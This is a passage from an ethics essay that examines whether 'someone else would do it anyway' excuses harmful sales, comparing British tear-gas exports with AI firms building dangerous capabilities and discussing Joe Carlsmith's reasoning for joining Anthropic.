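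| Lesser evil | Refusing would have led to something worse, such as a more dangerous gas | Doing some harm, if no better choice was available |
| Not complicit | Britain did not knowingly contribute to the repression | Sharing the blame for what the police did |

Showing that a sale did no extra harm is harder than Hammond's remark suggests. An additional seller can lower the price, so the police can buy more gas or spend the savings on something else. In 2015 Britain also licensed a firm to sell Hong Kong an unlimited quantity of tear gas and other riot equipment. Christensen points out that a government that doesn't know how much it has allowed firms to sell can't know that the sales made no difference.

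Even if the minister could prove that someone else would make the sale, it might still be wrong. Christensen describes a case invented by the philosopher Victor Tadros. A soldier is about to kill a villager, but offers a traveller called Jim some jelly beans to do it instead. Jim would surely be wrong to kill the villager for sweets, even though the villager will die either way. The no-difference argument therefore fails at its last step, because an act that changes no outcome can be wrong for other reasons.

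Jim gets his jelly beans only if he kills the villager, whereas most arms dealers get paid even if the weapons are destroyed the day they arrive. An AI company is even less like Jim, since nearly all its customers want help with something harmless.

Christensen suggests that the arms dealer nevertheless does something disrespectful by treating other people's vulnerability as a chance to make money. A funeral director also profits from misfortune, but does so by making it easier to bear. A company that sells biological AI to vaccine researchers resembles the funeral director. One that wins customers by advertising looser safeguards is more like the arms dealer, unless the looser safeguards only let through harmless work.

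The lesser-evil defence comes from the harder choice in Williams's original story about Jim, in which a soldier is about to kill 20 villagers but will spare 19 if Jim kills one of them. Many people who reject utilitarianism think Jim may do it. Christensen says many of them would change their minds if the soldier instead asked Jim to kill someone from a neighbouring village, whom the soldier had never meant to harm.

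This distinction is a problem for a company that is ahead of its rivals. If Anthropic was right that Fable 5 could give a malicious user help that was unavailable elsewhere, the people it put at risk were like the person in the neighbouring village, because no rival yet threatened them in the same way. Anthropic could still argue that its safeguards protected them, but it could not excuse the risk by saying that someone else would have imposed it at the time.

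A supplier's claim that it isn't complicit is a separate one. Katz argues that shoppers who buy from companies that do wrong can contribute to the wrong, and be complicit in it, even if their purchases make no difference to it. If so, Britain could share the blame for the repression even if American gas would have done the same damage. How much blame a supplier deserves should also depend on what it knew and what precautions it took. A company that vets its users and is deceived by one of them is much less complicit than one that suspects a weapons project and keeps the account open.

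Christensen has an objection that doesn't depend on any of these answers. Protesters who learn that Britain sold the gas may reasonably conclude that Britain doesn't care what happens to them. That insult is a further harm, and an American sale would not have caused the same one. The objection is more persuasive for tear gas than for biological AI, because nobody knows in advance who the victims of an engineered virus would be.

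He also distinguishes sellers who will sell only if the sale is unlikely to make a difference from those who would sell regardless. The second group may still use the no-difference argument, but it doesn't guide their decision. One test of an AI company is therefore to ask what it would do if its rivals stopped. Anthropic has partly answered this with its conditional promise for CB-2.

### If every developer reasons this way

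Suppose five developers each build a dangerous capability because they expect the other four to build it. Each is right about the others, but if all five had held back, nobody would have built it. Together they caused the outcome that each considered inevitable.

A familiar response, known as universalising, is to ask what would happen if everyone acted in the same way. Glover discusses an objection from the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that the answer depends on how one describes the act. It would be terrible if every biologist worked on weapons, but the scientist in Glover's example is only taking a job that someone equally skilled would otherwise take. If everyone in that position did the same, there would be no more weapons research than before. Lyons concluded that once the description includes every relevant fact, universalising gives the same answer as looking at the consequences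 of the single act.

This justification is incomplete because the developers' choices depend on what they expect of one another. If all five follow the rule "build it only if a rival otherwise would", they may all build or all hold back, as in an assurance game. A company that publicly calls a capability inevitable makes the worse result, in which they all build it, a little more likely.

That reasoning works only if the others would follow the rule. Glover warns that universalising can be disastrous when it ignores what other people will actually do. A country in a nuclear standoff might disarm because it would be best if every country did, and then be destroyed by one that had not. A company likewise controls only its own choice, and it shouldn't act as though its rivals had stopped when they haven't.

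When rivals will not stop, there is good reason not to demand that a company act as if they had agreed to. But the company has options besides building or not building. It can offer to stop if named rivals do, support a law that would bind them all, or show governments its evidence of danger. If it has tried none of these, it has much less reason to call the outcome inevitable.

The no-difference argument can also do harm when people hear it. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of teaching notes on Glover's essay, explains that people could use the argument to rationalise terrible behaviour if it were widely believed. One solution would be to tell only a few careful people about it, but a company with thousands of employees, investors and regulators to persuade can't do that. If the company relies on the argument, every rival will learn it too, including those with worse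 safeguards.

### Joe Carlsmith's decision to join Anthropic

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith writes frankly about how he weighed these arguments. Carlsmith, a philosopher, had worked for about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on AI risk. In November 2025 he left to help Anthropic write the document that sets out how Claude should behave.

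He was thinking about superintelligence rather than biology. He thought there was a 10% or greater chance that the technology would destroy humanity's future, and that Anthropic might play an important part in that. He didn't believe any company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, or that better medicine and economic growth could justify the risk. In his view, the only viable justification was the possibility that "someone else will develop it anyways". He added that people use this argument badly, for example when they mainly want to be involved.

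This conclusion doesn't apply straightforwardly to biology. If the danger from a biological model is much smaller than the danger Carlsmith had in mind, its medical benefits might justify building it without any appeal to what rivals would do. The company would then have to show that the danger is that small.

Carlsmith's case for Anthropic is a lesser-evil argument. He felt worse about the AI industry when he imagined it without the company. He thought Anthropic was unusually likely to study dangerous behaviour in its models, share what it found and support sensible regulation, and that this probably outweighed its contribution to the race. But he was less sure of this than he wanted to be. He noted that a fair comparison must include what Anthropic's staff would be doing if the company didn't exist, which is Glover's point about the scientist's other research. He was also wary of assuming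 that Anthropic would do the right thing if doing so would cripple the business.

Carlsmith didn't think his decision to join Anthropic depended entirely on whether the company does more good than harm. He wrote that an employee by default strengthens whatever the organisation is already doing, but that someone whose own work is valuable enough can be right to join a harmful organisation. He hoped to do good by doing his job better than someone else would, while George could reduce the harm only by doing his job worse than the other chemist.

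If Anthropic would otherwise have hired someone almost as good, he can claim credit only for doing the work slightly better than that person would have. He did argue that he was especially well suited to this work, which is the kind of reason he needs to give.

Carlsmith also considered the argument that, if the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, perhaps Anthropic should do what it wants every developer to do, and stop. He rejected this because some developers seem determined to go ahead whatever anyone else does, so their choices don't follow the same reasoning as Anthropic's. That is a strong reply to the demand that Anthropic shut down alone, but it applies much less to developers that would stop if others did. Carlsmith wanted Anthropic to be ready to join a coordinated halt.

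One commenter thought the post read like a complete argument for refusing the job, and accused Carlsmith of straining to defend a decision he knew was wrong. Another replied that Carlsmith had simply weighed the arguments differently. Nobody can tell from the post whether he knew the decision was wrong, so the accusation adds little.

The same critic made a better point, that Carlsmith could have worked against the whole race, perhaps as a diplomat or lobbyist for an international treaty. Carlsmith did discuss whether people should campaign for restraint from outside the companies, and answered that insiders can sometimes promote it just as well. But he said much of his uncertainty was about whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere. He chose not to explain his thinking on that, so readers can't check the comparison that mattered most to his critic.

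A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why Carlsmith felt comfortable taking shares in the company. Someone who helps to shape Claude may one day have to conclude that further training is unsafe, and ideally wouldn't lose a fortune by saying so. Carlsmith had written that he would arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave and to see the shares lose value, but he accepted that some risk of bias remained. Turning down the shares would have reduced that risk further.

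Carlsmith thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own and turn to advocacy or public safety research. A commenter asked what conditions would make that right, and wondered whether investors would then replace Amodei with someone who put profit first. The commenter understood that the Long-Term Benefit Trust controlled three of the five board seats in November 2024, but that a large enough majority of shareholders might be able to change the trust and then the board. Carlsmith's post names no conditions for dropping out, so he and his colleagues could keep finding reasons to wait, because at each stage someone else would still be willing to continue.
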